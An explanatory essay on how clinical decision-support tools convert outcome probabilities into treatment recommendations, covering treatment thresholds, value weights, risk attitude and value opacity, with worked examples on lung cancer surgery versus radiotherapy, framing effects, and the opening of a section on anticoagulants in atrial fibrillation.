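# How treatment recommendation tools handle risk, and what physicians can see of it

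## How a tool turns uncertain outcomes into a recommendation

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some of these tools only estimate a risk, such as the chance that a spot on a mammogram is cancer. Others recommend an action, such as starting an anticoagulant, changing a dose or choosing one antidepressant over another. The tools include short equations that a doctor could work out by hand, systems trained on hospital records and, more recently, large language models, which generate text in answer to a question.

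Hardly any treatment has a certain result, so a recommendation depends on how likely cure, relapse, side effects and death are under each option. It also depends on a rule for turning those probabilities into a choice. Trials and hospital records can in principle settle the probabilities but not the rule, which has to contain some view of how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, or of whether a longer life is worth a greater chance of dying soon.

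Researchers in medical decision analysis have for decades kept the probability of an outcome separate from its utility, a number that expresses how good the outcome is to someone. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency, for whom growth hormone might add a little height or nothing. His doctor may weigh the rare harms of two years of daily injections against a gain that will probably be small. The boy may feel that even a chance of two centimetres is worth the effort, and the insurer and the drug company may have different views again. All four could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about the prescription because they assign different utilities to the outcomes.

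### The treatment threshold

The best-known rule in this field dates from 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further information. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It starts from four utilities: U1 for a sick patient who gets the treatment, U2 for a healthy patient who gets it, U3 for a sick patient who goes without and U4 for a healthy patient who goes without. If p is the probability of disease, the average utilities are:

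- treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The net benefit of treating a sick person is B = U1 − U3. The net harm of treating a healthy person is H = U4 − U2. Treating therefore has the higher average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The threshold is 10% when B is nine times H and 20% when B is four times H. This fits ordinary practice in extreme cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

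The formula depends only on the ratio of B to H, so any cut-off (the probability at which the output changes from one recommendation to the other) implies a ratio, even if whoever set it never calculated one. Cut-offs can be chosen in several ways. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (2026) uses three with a single model, which estimates the probability that a urine culture will be positive. For the main analysis, the researchers lowered the cut-off one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians did in every demographic group. They also tried 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians in an earlier study would treat, and the cut-off at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most.

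That last method isn't neutral, though it sounds it, because the weight it gives to benefit over harm depends on how common the disease is. For a model with accurate probabilities, it amounts to setting the cut-off at the prevalence of the disease. If one patient in five has an infection, the method weights the benefit of treatment at four times the harm. If one in ten has it, the benefit is weighted at nine times the harm, even though the treatment is the same.

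The harm side, H, may also include things a physician would not expect. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a hospital programme, PREDICT, that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at several cut-offs. The team then chooses a cut-off partly on operational feasibility. This is sensible, since staff stop responding to alerts that come constantly, but it means that H includes staff time as well as harm to patients.

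The 1975 formula assumes that no further test is available, and it covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of testing. It derives one probability above which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails.

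Doctors often do not start treatment at the calculated threshold. For tuberculosis with a negative sputum smear, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* reports a calculated threshold of about 2–3%, compared with 20–50% when clinicians go by intuition. The calculated threshold implies that the benefit of treatment is 30 to 50 times the harm, while the clinicians' threshold implies that it is one to four times the harm. The clinicians' estimates of the underlying probabilities were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to come from how they weigh benefit against harm. They may overrate the harm of needless treatment, or the calculation may leave out harms that they see.

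### Value weights, risk attitude and unreliable probabilities

People often call a tool "cautious" or "aggressive" as if that were a single property. At least three different things can make it so.

A value weight is how much one outcome counts relative to another. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider a patient who has finished the first months of treatment for a blood clot in a vein and must decide whether to keep taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Continuing is worthwhile when the patient's risk of a new clot, times 0.81, exceeds 0.048 times the weight of a bleed relative to a clot.

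If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is a 5.9% risk of recurrence. According to the preference studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. On the same trial data, a patient with a 3% risk should therefore stop the drug under either of the first two weightings but continue it under the third.

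Risk attitude is how much weight the spread of possible outcomes, especially the bad ones, gets in addition to their average. Suppose option A gives a patient 5 years of life for certain, while option B gives 10 years with a probability of 60% and immediate death otherwise. Option A averages 5 years, and option B averages 0.6 × 10 = 6 years. A risk-neutral tool ranks options by their average alone, so it picks B.

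A risk-averse rule accepts a somewhat lower average for more safety. It usually relies on a utility function in which each further year adds less than the year before, such as the square root of the number of years. With this function, option A has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and option B has a utility of 0.6 × √10, or about 1.90. Squaring 1.90 converts it back into years, so B is worth the same as 3.6 certain years, well below the 5 years from A. The chance of surviving B would have to be about 71% for the two options to be equal, compared with 50% under the risk-neutral rule.

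A curve like this could mean that the patient cares less about year ten than about year one, or that they dislike taking risks with their life. The square root does not distinguish between the two. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility represents them separately.

Much of health economics is built on risk neutrality. Its standard unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the QALY, including that people are indifferent between a guaranteed extra year and a 50% chance of two extra years with a 50% chance of none. A tool that maximises average QALYs makes this assumption in every recommendation, and would recommend B for any patient whose years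 are all in full health. The paper also describes GRACE, a newer framework that drops the assumption and derives a risk-adjusted QALY.

The quality weights in a QALY can also reflect some risk attitude. Researchers often measure these weights with the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in a lesser state of health for certain and taking a gamble between full health and death. Someone who dislikes gambles will turn down most of them, which gives the lesser state a high weight.

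Statisticians who build treatment rules can also express caution with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of possible outcomes. Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, formally define it as the average of the outcome's quantiles from 0 up to α. Option A's CVaR is 5 years at every α. For option B, the worst tenth of outcomes is all deaths, so the CVaR at α = 10% is 0. The worst half is four-fifths deaths and one-fifth ten-year survival, which averages 2 years. The two options tie at α = 80%, and B has the higher CVaR only above that.

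The choice of criterion matters for real treatments too. *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data* (2024) gives the example of radiotherapy. A rule that maximises average survival can favour radiotherapy because of large gains among patients who were already going to do fairly well, even when the patients who do worst survive for a much shorter time. CVaR guards against this, but it leaves out every outcome outside the tail. With α at 40% or below, option B would score 0 even if survivors lived for 40 years instead of 10.

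Fang and colleagues first estimate the whole distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then apply the criterion. Software built this way can switch between the average, CVaR and a rule that weights losses more heavily than gains without estimating the outcomes again.

A recommendation also depends on how the tool handles probabilities that may be wrong. Suppose the 60% in option B comes from a small group of patients, and the true figure could be between 45% and 75%. A tool that marks down poorly supported treatments might calculate with 45%. Option B then averages 4.5 years and the tool recommends A, even though it is risk-neutral about years of life. Researchers who train systems on hospital records call this use of a low estimate pessimism.

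These forms of caution can look identical from outside. Qi, Pang and Liu (2019) point out in *Estimating Individualized Decision Rules with Tail Controls* that a CVaR-type rule is also the rule that does best in the worst case when the probabilities may be off by a limited amount. In the example, if the probability of any outcome may be up to a quarter higher than estimated, the worst case for B is a 50% chance of death and an average of 5 years, which is also B's CVaR at 80%.

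| Rule | Option A | Option B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years | 5 | 6 | B |
| Average QALYs, if years after B have a quality weight of 0.8 | 5 | 4.8 | A |
| Square-root utility, converted back to certain years | 5 | 3.6 | A |
| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 5 | 2 | A |
| Average years, with survival marked down to 45% | 5 | 4.5 | A |

Four of the five rules recommend A, and a physician who sees only "A" cannot tell which rule the tool used. If it recommended A because of the quality weight, the physician should ask how the patient feels about living with the side effects of B. If the reason was risk aversion, the physician should ask whether the patient would accept the risk of B. If the reason was sparse data, asking the patient would help little, and a better study or a specialist's opinion might help more.

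### Who sets the cut-off

Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, take up the question of who should make this choice. They start from the fact that many medical AI systems produce a probability, and that developers must then decide what the clinician gets to see. They describe three designs:

- The software hides the probability and applies a built-in cut-off, so that a probability of cancer above, say, 70% appears as "recall recommended".
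- The software displays the probability, and the clinician and patient decide what to do with it.
- The software combines the probability with a profile of the patient's values and attitude to risk, and produces a recommendation fitted to that patient.

Birch and colleagues reject the built-in cut-off, using breast cancer screening as their example. A mammogram reader has to decide whether to recall a woman for further investigation, typically a biopsy. A lower cut-off for recall means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms, and women differ in how they weigh these two errors. Birch and colleagues argue that in clinical care the cut-off should reflect the values of the woman who will live with the result, so no single cut-off would suit everyone.

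The argument depends most on its claim about whose values should count. Someone could accept everything else and still hold that a screening programme should treat all women alike. The treatment threshold does give the argument some support, though. Taken literally, a 70% cut-off implies that recalling a healthy woman does more than twice as much harm as recalling a woman with cancer does good. The 70% is only an illustration, and hardly anyone would defend those weights for breast screening. But a programmer could just as easily write down such a number without noticing what it implies.

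*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), a statistical guidance paper, similarly advises researchers to choose the cut-off after discussion with clinical experts and patient groups. It says a single cut-off is unlikely to be acceptable for all settings and individuals.

The comment leaves out capacity, which is often the reason for using AI in screening. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) deals with software that removes low-risk mammograms from the radiologists' pile. It sets the cut-off so that the total number of missed cancers stays the same. Cancers missed among the removed images are offset by those that radiologists catch in the rest because they have fewer images to read. If radiologists find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the remaining images, the cut-off can be 0.05 on the model's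 score, and the caseload falls by about 36%. If they find 70%, the cut-off can be 0.09, and the caseload falls by about 53%. Under this rule, some women whose images no radiologist reads bear a risk for the benefit of others. A questionnaire about one woman's preferences would not capture that trade-off, and a fully personal cut-off might make it impossible.

For the recommendation fitted to the patient, Birch and colleagues propose a questionnaire modelled on those that financial advisers give to investors. It might ask a woman whether she would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than miss a malignant one. They concede several difficulties:

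- The wording of the questions can change the answers. People also depart from their usual attitude on particular occasions, so the questionnaire should let a patient say so.
- Many patients do not know what over-diagnosis is, and some have no preferences about such outcomes. The software still needs a sensible default cut-off for them.
- A probability from a small or unrepresentative dataset can look more precise than it is, in which case a range would be more honest.
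- Clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use a patient's risk profile, and the task is harder than following a fixed cut-off.

The default seems the most awkward of these, because the developer's cut-off still applies to every patient who skips the questionnaire or has no settled view. If most patients are like that, the fitted design works much like the built-in one. A trial could show how many there would be, but the comment reports none. It does report a survey of US patient-advocacy groups, in which most respondents disliked the idea of a reader or an algorithm hiding uncertainty from them. People who join such groups probably want more say than the average patient.

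Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article in which Creel explains the work, differs slightly from the comment itself. The article reports a recommendation to display the probability and a concern that the fitted recommendation leaves out the doctor. The comment supports both approaches, provided that a clinician can overturn the result. Displaying the probability also has a weakness, because it leaves the weighing to the clinician, whose cut-off, judging by the tuberculosis figures, may be ten times the calculated one and just as invisible to the patient.

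### Value opacity

When a tool has a built-in cut-off, Stanford HAI notes, the doctor knows neither the probability nor the cut-off. This is a simple case of value opacity, which means that the user cannot see the value weights or the risk attitude behind a recommendation. Value opacity can persist even when the software explains its prediction in detail.

Most explanation methods for medical AI show which inputs drove the output, as a ranked list of features or a heat map over an image. A list of inputs cannot include the cut-off for recommending treatment, because the cut-off is a constant. Suppose two hospitals install the same model for the same disease, but one sets the cut-off at 10% and the other at 20%. A patient with an estimated probability of 15% gets "treat" at the first hospital and "do not treat" at the second, but both explanations list the same features, in the same order,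 with the same contributions. A table of utilities that the software applies after the prediction is left out too, because it is not an input to the model.

Systems that learn to recommend treatments directly are even harder to inspect, since they may have no separate cut-off to disclose. In a system trained by reinforcement learning, the weights given to different outcomes are part of the reward function, the score that the system learns to maximise. In a system trained on doctors' past choices, the weights are implicit in those choices. An explanation that lists the inputs behind a recommendation might show that a patient's age counted against surgery, but it would not show why. The reason could be a matter of probability, because older patients die more often on the operating table, or a value judgement, because the doctors in the training data thought that older patients had less to gain.

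*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) recounts a case that one author heard from a friend. She had been through a gruelling course of chemotherapy that removed her cancer, and a system then predicted that another round would make recurrence much less likely. The staff pressed her to accept, but could not tell her how the system had been trained, for which cancers it was reliable or which factors lay behind the prediction. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it shows how a prediction can be treated as a recommendation. The system had estimated the effect on recurrence, but it was still up to her to decide whether the lower risk was worth another round of chemotherapy.

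As a remedy, Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", in which developers tell clinicians what values went into the design, how they tested the system and when they will audit it. This would reveal a deliberately chosen cut-off, but it would reveal less about weights that came from the training data without anyone choosing them.

Physicians can sometimes infer the weights from experience. Those interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) had noticed that AI systems tend to favour sensitivity and produce false positives as a result, which is the pattern a low cut-off creates. But physicians need many cases with known outcomes to see such a pattern, and they can rarely infer the weights from a single recommendation. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, 2026), summarised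 in the trade article *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests physical therapy. Both recommendations are clinically defensible, so a doctor who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a financial motive.

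Language models can state their reasons in words. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested them on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. The models frequently acknowledged the values on both sides, but when the researchers repeated the same case, the models chose very consistently, even where physicians were sharply divided. The weight that decided between the values was visible only in this pattern of choices, not in the written reasons.

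## Surgery or radiotherapy for lung cancer: measuring patients' attitudes to risk

A tool that is supposed to follow a patient's attitude to risk must first measure it. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) tried to do this in *Fallacy of the five-year survival in lung cancer*, more than forty years before Birch and colleagues proposed their questionnaire. They studied patients with operable tumours who could have either surgery or radiotherapy. Surgery seemed to offer a better chance of surviving five years, but it meant opening the chest, and some patients died of the operation. Radiotherapy carried no comparable immediate risk.

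A doctor who goes by five-year survival will recommend surgery to all of these patients. This measure only counts who is alive at five years, so a death on the operating table counts the same as a death four and a half years later. Life expectancy accounts for the time before death, but Pauker and McNeil (1981) object that, like five-year survival, it ignores patients' preferences.

McNeil and colleagues interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to risks that included immediate death. They then combined these attitudes with survival data for surgery and radiotherapy and found that radiotherapy was the better choice for several of the patients.

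### From certainty equivalents to a recommendation

The interviews relied on a kind of lottery question, which Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, describe and criticise. The patient considers a gamble with a 50% chance of a long life and a 50% chance of dying immediately. The certainty equivalent is the number of guaranteed years that the patient finds exactly as good as the gamble. (The standard gamble varies the probability instead.)

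Suppose a gamble offers a patient an even chance of living 10 years or dying immediately, and the patient would accept no fewer than 2.5 guaranteed years instead. A risk-neutral person would require at least 5. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and 10 years a utility of 1, the gamble has an average utility of 0.5, so 2.5 years must also have a utility of 0.5 for this patient.

Further questions give more points on the curve. If the patient would swap a 50-50 gamble between 2.5 and 10 years for 5.6 guaranteed years, then 5.6 years has a utility of 0.75. If she would swap a 50-50 gamble between immediate death and 2.5 years for 7.5 guaranteed months, then 7.5 months has a utility of 0.25. The curve through these points climbs steeply at first and then flattens. These particular answers fit the square-root function.

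To turn the curve into a recommendation, the analyst needs to know how long patients live after each treatment. The following figures come from an experiment that McNeil and Pauker published with other colleagues in 1982.

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment period | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

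A rough calculation can assume that patients who survive the treatment but die within the first year live for six months, those who die between the first and fifth years live for three years, and those who survive longer live for ten years. Each treatment is then a gamble with known probabilities, and the curve converts it into an equivalent number of guaranteed years.

| Rule | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Recommendation |
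|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 34% | 22% | Surgery |
| Average years of life | 4.5 | 4.0 | Surgery |
| Patient who would swap the 10-year gamble for 2.5 years (square-root curve) | 3.3 | 3.3 | Almost a tie |
| Patient who would swap it for 1.25 years (cube-root curve) | 2.7 | 3.0 | Radiotherapy |

With curves of this type, the recommendation changes at a certainty equivalent of about 2.4 years. The table also shows that a patient has to be fairly risk-averse before radiotherapy is recommended, since 2.4 years is less than half the answer a risk-neutral patient would give.

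Surgery's advantage in average survival depends on what happens after the fifth year. Under the same assumptions, patients in both groups live an average of 2.8 to 2.9 of the first five years. A patient who does not much care about the distant future therefore has little reason to accept a 10% risk of dying from surgery.

The survival curves of the two treatments still cross in more recent data. *Comparison of surgical and radiotherapy outcomes in octogenarians* analyses US registry records of patients in their eighties with early-stage disease. Patients who had surgery did worse for the first seven months, because of deaths around the operation, and better afterwards. Their median survival was 67 months, compared with 33 for radiotherapy. Surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so the operation probably accounts for only part of that gap.

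Most patients may not share the aversion that McNeil and colleagues found. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, people chose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments that differed in five attributes. The chance of being alive after five years mattered most to them, and more than half always picked the treatment with the highest chance of survival. These patients may care about survival above everything else, in which case the traditional measure suits them well, or they may have settled on a simple rule to get through a series of difficult comparisons. In the 1978 interviews, by contrast, patients were asked to consider a 50% chance of dying at once, which could make almost anyone cautious.

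### How much the answer depends on the question

Bursztajn and Hamm wonder whether patients would seem less risk-averse if the bad outcome in the lottery were death in a week instead of immediate death. In a later study of cancer of the larynx, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) used death in a few months as the bad outcome. They asked 37 healthy firefighters and managers to weigh length of life against keeping their voice, and found that about 20% would choose radiation over surgery to keep it.

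Some attitudes do not fit into a lottery about years of life. Bursztajn and Hamm give the example of a patient with a moral rule against suicide, who may refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death and so look extremely risk-averse. Another patient may think that death during an operation is quick and dignified, but the questions offer no way to express this. Patients who have just learned that they are seriously ill may also be too frightened to think about matters they would normally consider important, such as the effect on their families. Bursztajn and Hamm suggest borrowing from the psychiatric interview, in which a supportive relationship helps the patient to think more freely, though this would be difficult to reproduce in software.

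There is also some evidence that these problems occur. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005) note that treatment recommendations from decision analysis often vary with the method used to ask about preferences. *Evidence for the rapid construction of preference during utility assessments* reports that people often construct their preferences while they are answering. If so, asking more carefully may not uncover a settled attitude, because the patient may not have had one before the interview.

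In the lung cancer calculation, a patient who answers "3 years" to the 10-year gamble should have surgery, while one who answers "2 years" should have radiotherapy. The same person could easily give either answer on different days.

The best-known demonstration of how wording affects medical choices also concerns lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients were alive at three successive points: 90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiotherapy. Others read the same results as the number who had died: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiotherapy.

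In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of respondents chose radiotherapy when they read about survival, compared with 44% when they read about deaths. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching page on Statistics.com, says that 84% of the physicians chose surgery in the survival version and 50% in the mortality version, though it paraphrases the wording.

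Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, quote smaller overall differences from the same experiment, with the share choosing surgery falling from 75% to 58%. The 1982 researchers also varied whether they named the treatments, so the two accounts may cover different respondents.

Macchi and Zulato suggest another explanation for the effect, that many people misread the mortality version. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 from the operation, but a reader may take them as additional. A reader who adds up the figures gets 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients (10 + 32 + 66) and 101 among 100 radiotherapy patients (0 + 23 + 78). Surgery then appears to lead to more deaths in the long run, when it actually leads to fewer.

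They first repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects. With the original wording, 81% chose surgery in the survival version and 20% in the mortality version. In a second experiment with 180 students, some read a version that listed the deaths separately, as 10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. In this version, 73% chose surgery when they read about survival and 71% when they read about deaths, so the framing effect almost disappeared.

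A third experiment, with 430 people, used only mortality figures. Of those who saw the original running totals, 17% chose surgery, compared with 69% of those who saw the deaths listed separately. About half of the first group thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of the second. Many in the first group who chose radiotherapy gave its long-term results as their reason, although those results are worse than surgery's.

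This is strong evidence that misreading produced most of the effect in these Italian samples. Misreading may explain less of the original result, because the shift in 1982 was much smaller: 17 or 26 percentage points, depending on the account, compared with 61 in the first replication. Macchi and Zulato also mention an earlier experiment that found a framing effect even when it listed deaths by interval.

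All of these respondents were choosing for an imaginary illness. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied 100 actual decisions about further treatment for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively, but found no significant association. But the physicians chose their own words and may have adapted them to what the patient already wanted, so the study cannot rule out an effect.

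The framing experiments are a problem for any tool that asks patients about their attitude to risk, because it has to choose some wording for its questions. They are at least as much of a problem for a tool that only displays probabilities and leaves the choice to the patient. The people in the 1982 experiment read survival figures and picked a treatment, as a patient using such a tool would, rather than filling in a risk questionnaire.

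Developers could reduce the problem by listing deaths separately for each period and checking that patients understand the numbers. They could also measure a patient's attitude to risk in two ways and see whether the recommendation stays the same. If it changes, the clinician should know that either the patient is close to the point where the treatments are equally good, or the measurement is too unreliable to use.

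### Dislike of risk without a curved utility

The calculation above attributes all of the patient's caution to her utility curve, but she may value all ten years equally and dislike gambling with her life. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this. *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) summarises the theory as describing a person with three functions: a probability function for what she believes about the world, a utility function for what she wants, and a risk function, r, for how she pursues what she wants when she cannot be sure of getting it.

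To value a gamble with two outcomes, start with the utility of the worse outcome. Then add the gain from getting the better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to a gain that she might not get. A 60% chance of 10 years, with immediate death otherwise, is then worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 years, even though each year counts the same. Square-root utility also gave 3.6 years, but because later years counted for less.

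Both patients also give the same answer to the 10-year lottery. The square-root patient values a 50% chance of 10 years at 2.5 years, and so does the patient with r(p) = p², for whom it is worth 0.25 × 10. Their answers differ on the follow-up question, a 50-50 gamble between 2.5 and 10 years. The square-root patient wants 5.6 guaranteed years in place of the gamble, while the other patient would accept 2.5 + 0.25 × 7.5, or about 4.4.

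The difference also matters when no gamble is involved. Suppose a treatment is certain to extend a patient's life from 2.5 years to 10, but has a lasting side effect that halves the value of every year. Under the square-root curve, the treatment is worth the same as no treatment. For a patient who values each year equally, it is worth twice as much as no treatment. If a tool treated her dislike of gambling as a sign that she values later years less, it could give her bad advice about a choice that involves no risk.

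With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the value of the worst and adds each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For the lung cancer figures, surgery is still slightly ahead when r(p) = p², at 2.4 years to radiotherapy's 2.3. When r(p) = p³, radiotherapy is ahead, at 1.7 years to 1.4.

In her 2017 paper on HIV cure studies, Buchak argues that high-risk gambles that do not maximise expected utility can be both rational and beneficial. Economists have traditionally treated departures from expected utility as mistakes, and some of the resulting preferences still strike many people as irrational.

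### Whose attitude should count

Even if a tool could measure risk attitudes reliably, its developers would still have to decide whether to use the patient's attitude, the doctor's or some standard one. At present the doctor's attitude often has an influence. Makins cites several studies in which it affected clinical decisions.

Doctors and patients can differ considerably in what they would accept. *Trading treatment toxicity for survival in locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer* asked patients and staff how large a survival benefit they would need to choose a more toxic treatment. For a 10% advantage in survival at three years, 60% of patients but only 15% of staff would consider adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy. This may reflect different value weights more than different risk attitudes, because the staff may think the side effects are worse.

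Staff do not always prefer the milder treatment, though. In *The use of expert surrogates to evaluate clinical trials*, a study from the 1980s, 81% of the experts said they would want surgery alone if they had a small, early lung tumour. They were choosing for themselves, and might have recommended something else to a patient who was more afraid of the operation.

Makins argues that the patient's attitude to risk should count. Doctors already accept that patients should judge how good or bad the possible outcomes are, and Makins gives two reasons for this. The first is autonomy. A doctor who chooses on a patient's behalf can respect the patient's right to decide by following the patient's values. The second is beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being. Getting what they prefer may be part of a patient's well-being, or their preferences may just be good evidence of what will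 benefit them. Either way, a doctor who wants to help should pay attention to those preferences.

Both reasons seem to apply to preferences about risk as well. A doctor who knows how a patient values each outcome, but not which gambles she would take, cannot work out what she would choose. And if her preferences between outcomes indicate what is good for her, it is hard to see why her preferences about risk would not.

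Respecting a patient's risk aversion can mean giving more treatment or less. In Makins's example, a patient has either a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease. Treatment cures the disease but has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Treating gives a middling result in either case, while withholding treatment could give the best result or the worst, so the risk-averse choice is to treat. For lung cancer, however, risk aversion favours the less invasive option. A tool with a setting marked "cautious" would have to make clear that the setting refers to the spread of outcomes, not the amount of treatment.

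Makins considers two objections to deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. The first is that, if Buchak is right that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire, it may be more like a style of decision-making. Some people list pros and cons and others go with their gut, but nobody expects a doctor to copy these habits when choosing for them. The second is that it would be odd for a doctor to defer to attitudes that patients themselves regret. For example, someone who always plays it safe may wish she could take the chances needed to gain something, and a habitual gambler may think himself foolhardy.

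Makins answers both by revising the principle so that doctors should defer to the risk attitude patients would endorse on reflection, rather than the one they happen to display. People can have desires about their risk attitudes even if those attitudes are not themselves desires. The revision also fits accounts on which acting autonomously means acting on the desires one wants to have.

This makes the measurement problem worse. A lottery question shows, at best, how a patient chooses now, and a tool would then have to ask whether she approves of choosing that way. *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* challenges the assumption that doctors can reliably identify these higher-order attitudes. Makins is optimistic because financial advisers and other professionals already measure risk attitudes, and cites Birch and colleagues in support of measuring them in healthcare. But investor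 questionnaires normally ask what risks people would take, not which attitude to risk they would like to have. There is also no obvious reason to stop at one level of reflection, since a patient might have doubts about the attitude she thinks she ought to endorse.

Other replies question deference itself. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?* (2023) challenges the assumption that satisfying people's preferences always makes them better off. Makins leaves open whether doctors should defer to irrational attitudes, and so does not fully answer this challenge. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) considers it difficult in practice and ethically fraught to weigh patients' immediate risk preferences against their reflective ones in mental healthcare. A patient in an acute episode may be willing to take risks that she would reject a month later,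 and the doctor has to decide which attitude is really the patient's.

Makins's position seems right, at least as a starting point, for a choice like the one between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Both treatments are medically defensible, the patient bears the consequences, and there is usually time to talk. Cases are harder when nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk.

A tool could then rank treatments by their average outcome, use the attitude of a typical patient, or assume strong risk aversion to avoid exposing anyone to a gamble they might have refused. In the worked example, surgery ranks first on average outcome, but radiotherapy ranks first under strong risk aversion. The typical patient's attitude is also hard to identify, because the 1978 interviews suggest a fear of immediate death, while the choice experiment suggests a desire for the best chance of long-term survival.

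A risk-averse default has some appeal when the patient would otherwise face a danger she has not agreed to. But with the figures above, 12 more patients in every 100 would be alive after five years if all of them had surgery. If the patient cannot speak for herself, an advance directive or a conversation with her family may be a better guide to the risks she would accept than any default.

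## Anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation: weighing strokes against bleeds

Atrial fibrillation is a common heart rhythm disorder in which clots can form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes an ischaemic stroke by cutting off blood to part of it. Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, say that anticoagulants cut the risk of stroke by about 65%. The drugs also make bleeding more likely. Most of the extra bleeds occur in the gut or elsewhere outside the skull, but some occur in the brain and, like a stroke, can kill or disable the patient.

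The risks in atrial fibrillation are small and return every year, unlike the 10% chance of dying on the first day in lung surgery. The recommendation therefore depends less on the patient's attitude to risk than on how much a bleed counts relative to a stroke. *Variation in Anticoagulant Recommendations by the Guidelines and Decision Tools* links the uneven use of anticoagulants partly to physicians' differing views of the two risks. Many patients at high risk of stroke go without an anticoagulant, while some at low risk take one.

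### A score with a cut-off

The most widely used tool, CHA2DS2-VASc, is a score that a doctor can add up without a computer. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, an age of 65 to 74 and female sex. It gives two points each for an age of 75 or more and a previous stroke or similar clot, so the total runs from 0 to 9.

The 2023 US guideline recommends an anticoagulant from a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 for men and 3 for women, and describes it as reasonable at one point less. The 2024 European guideline uses a newer version of the score, CHA2DS2-VA, which has no point for sex. It recommends treatment from 2 points and advises doctors to consider it at 1. The two guidelines give much the same advice, because the higher US cut-offs for women cancel out the extra point women get for sex.

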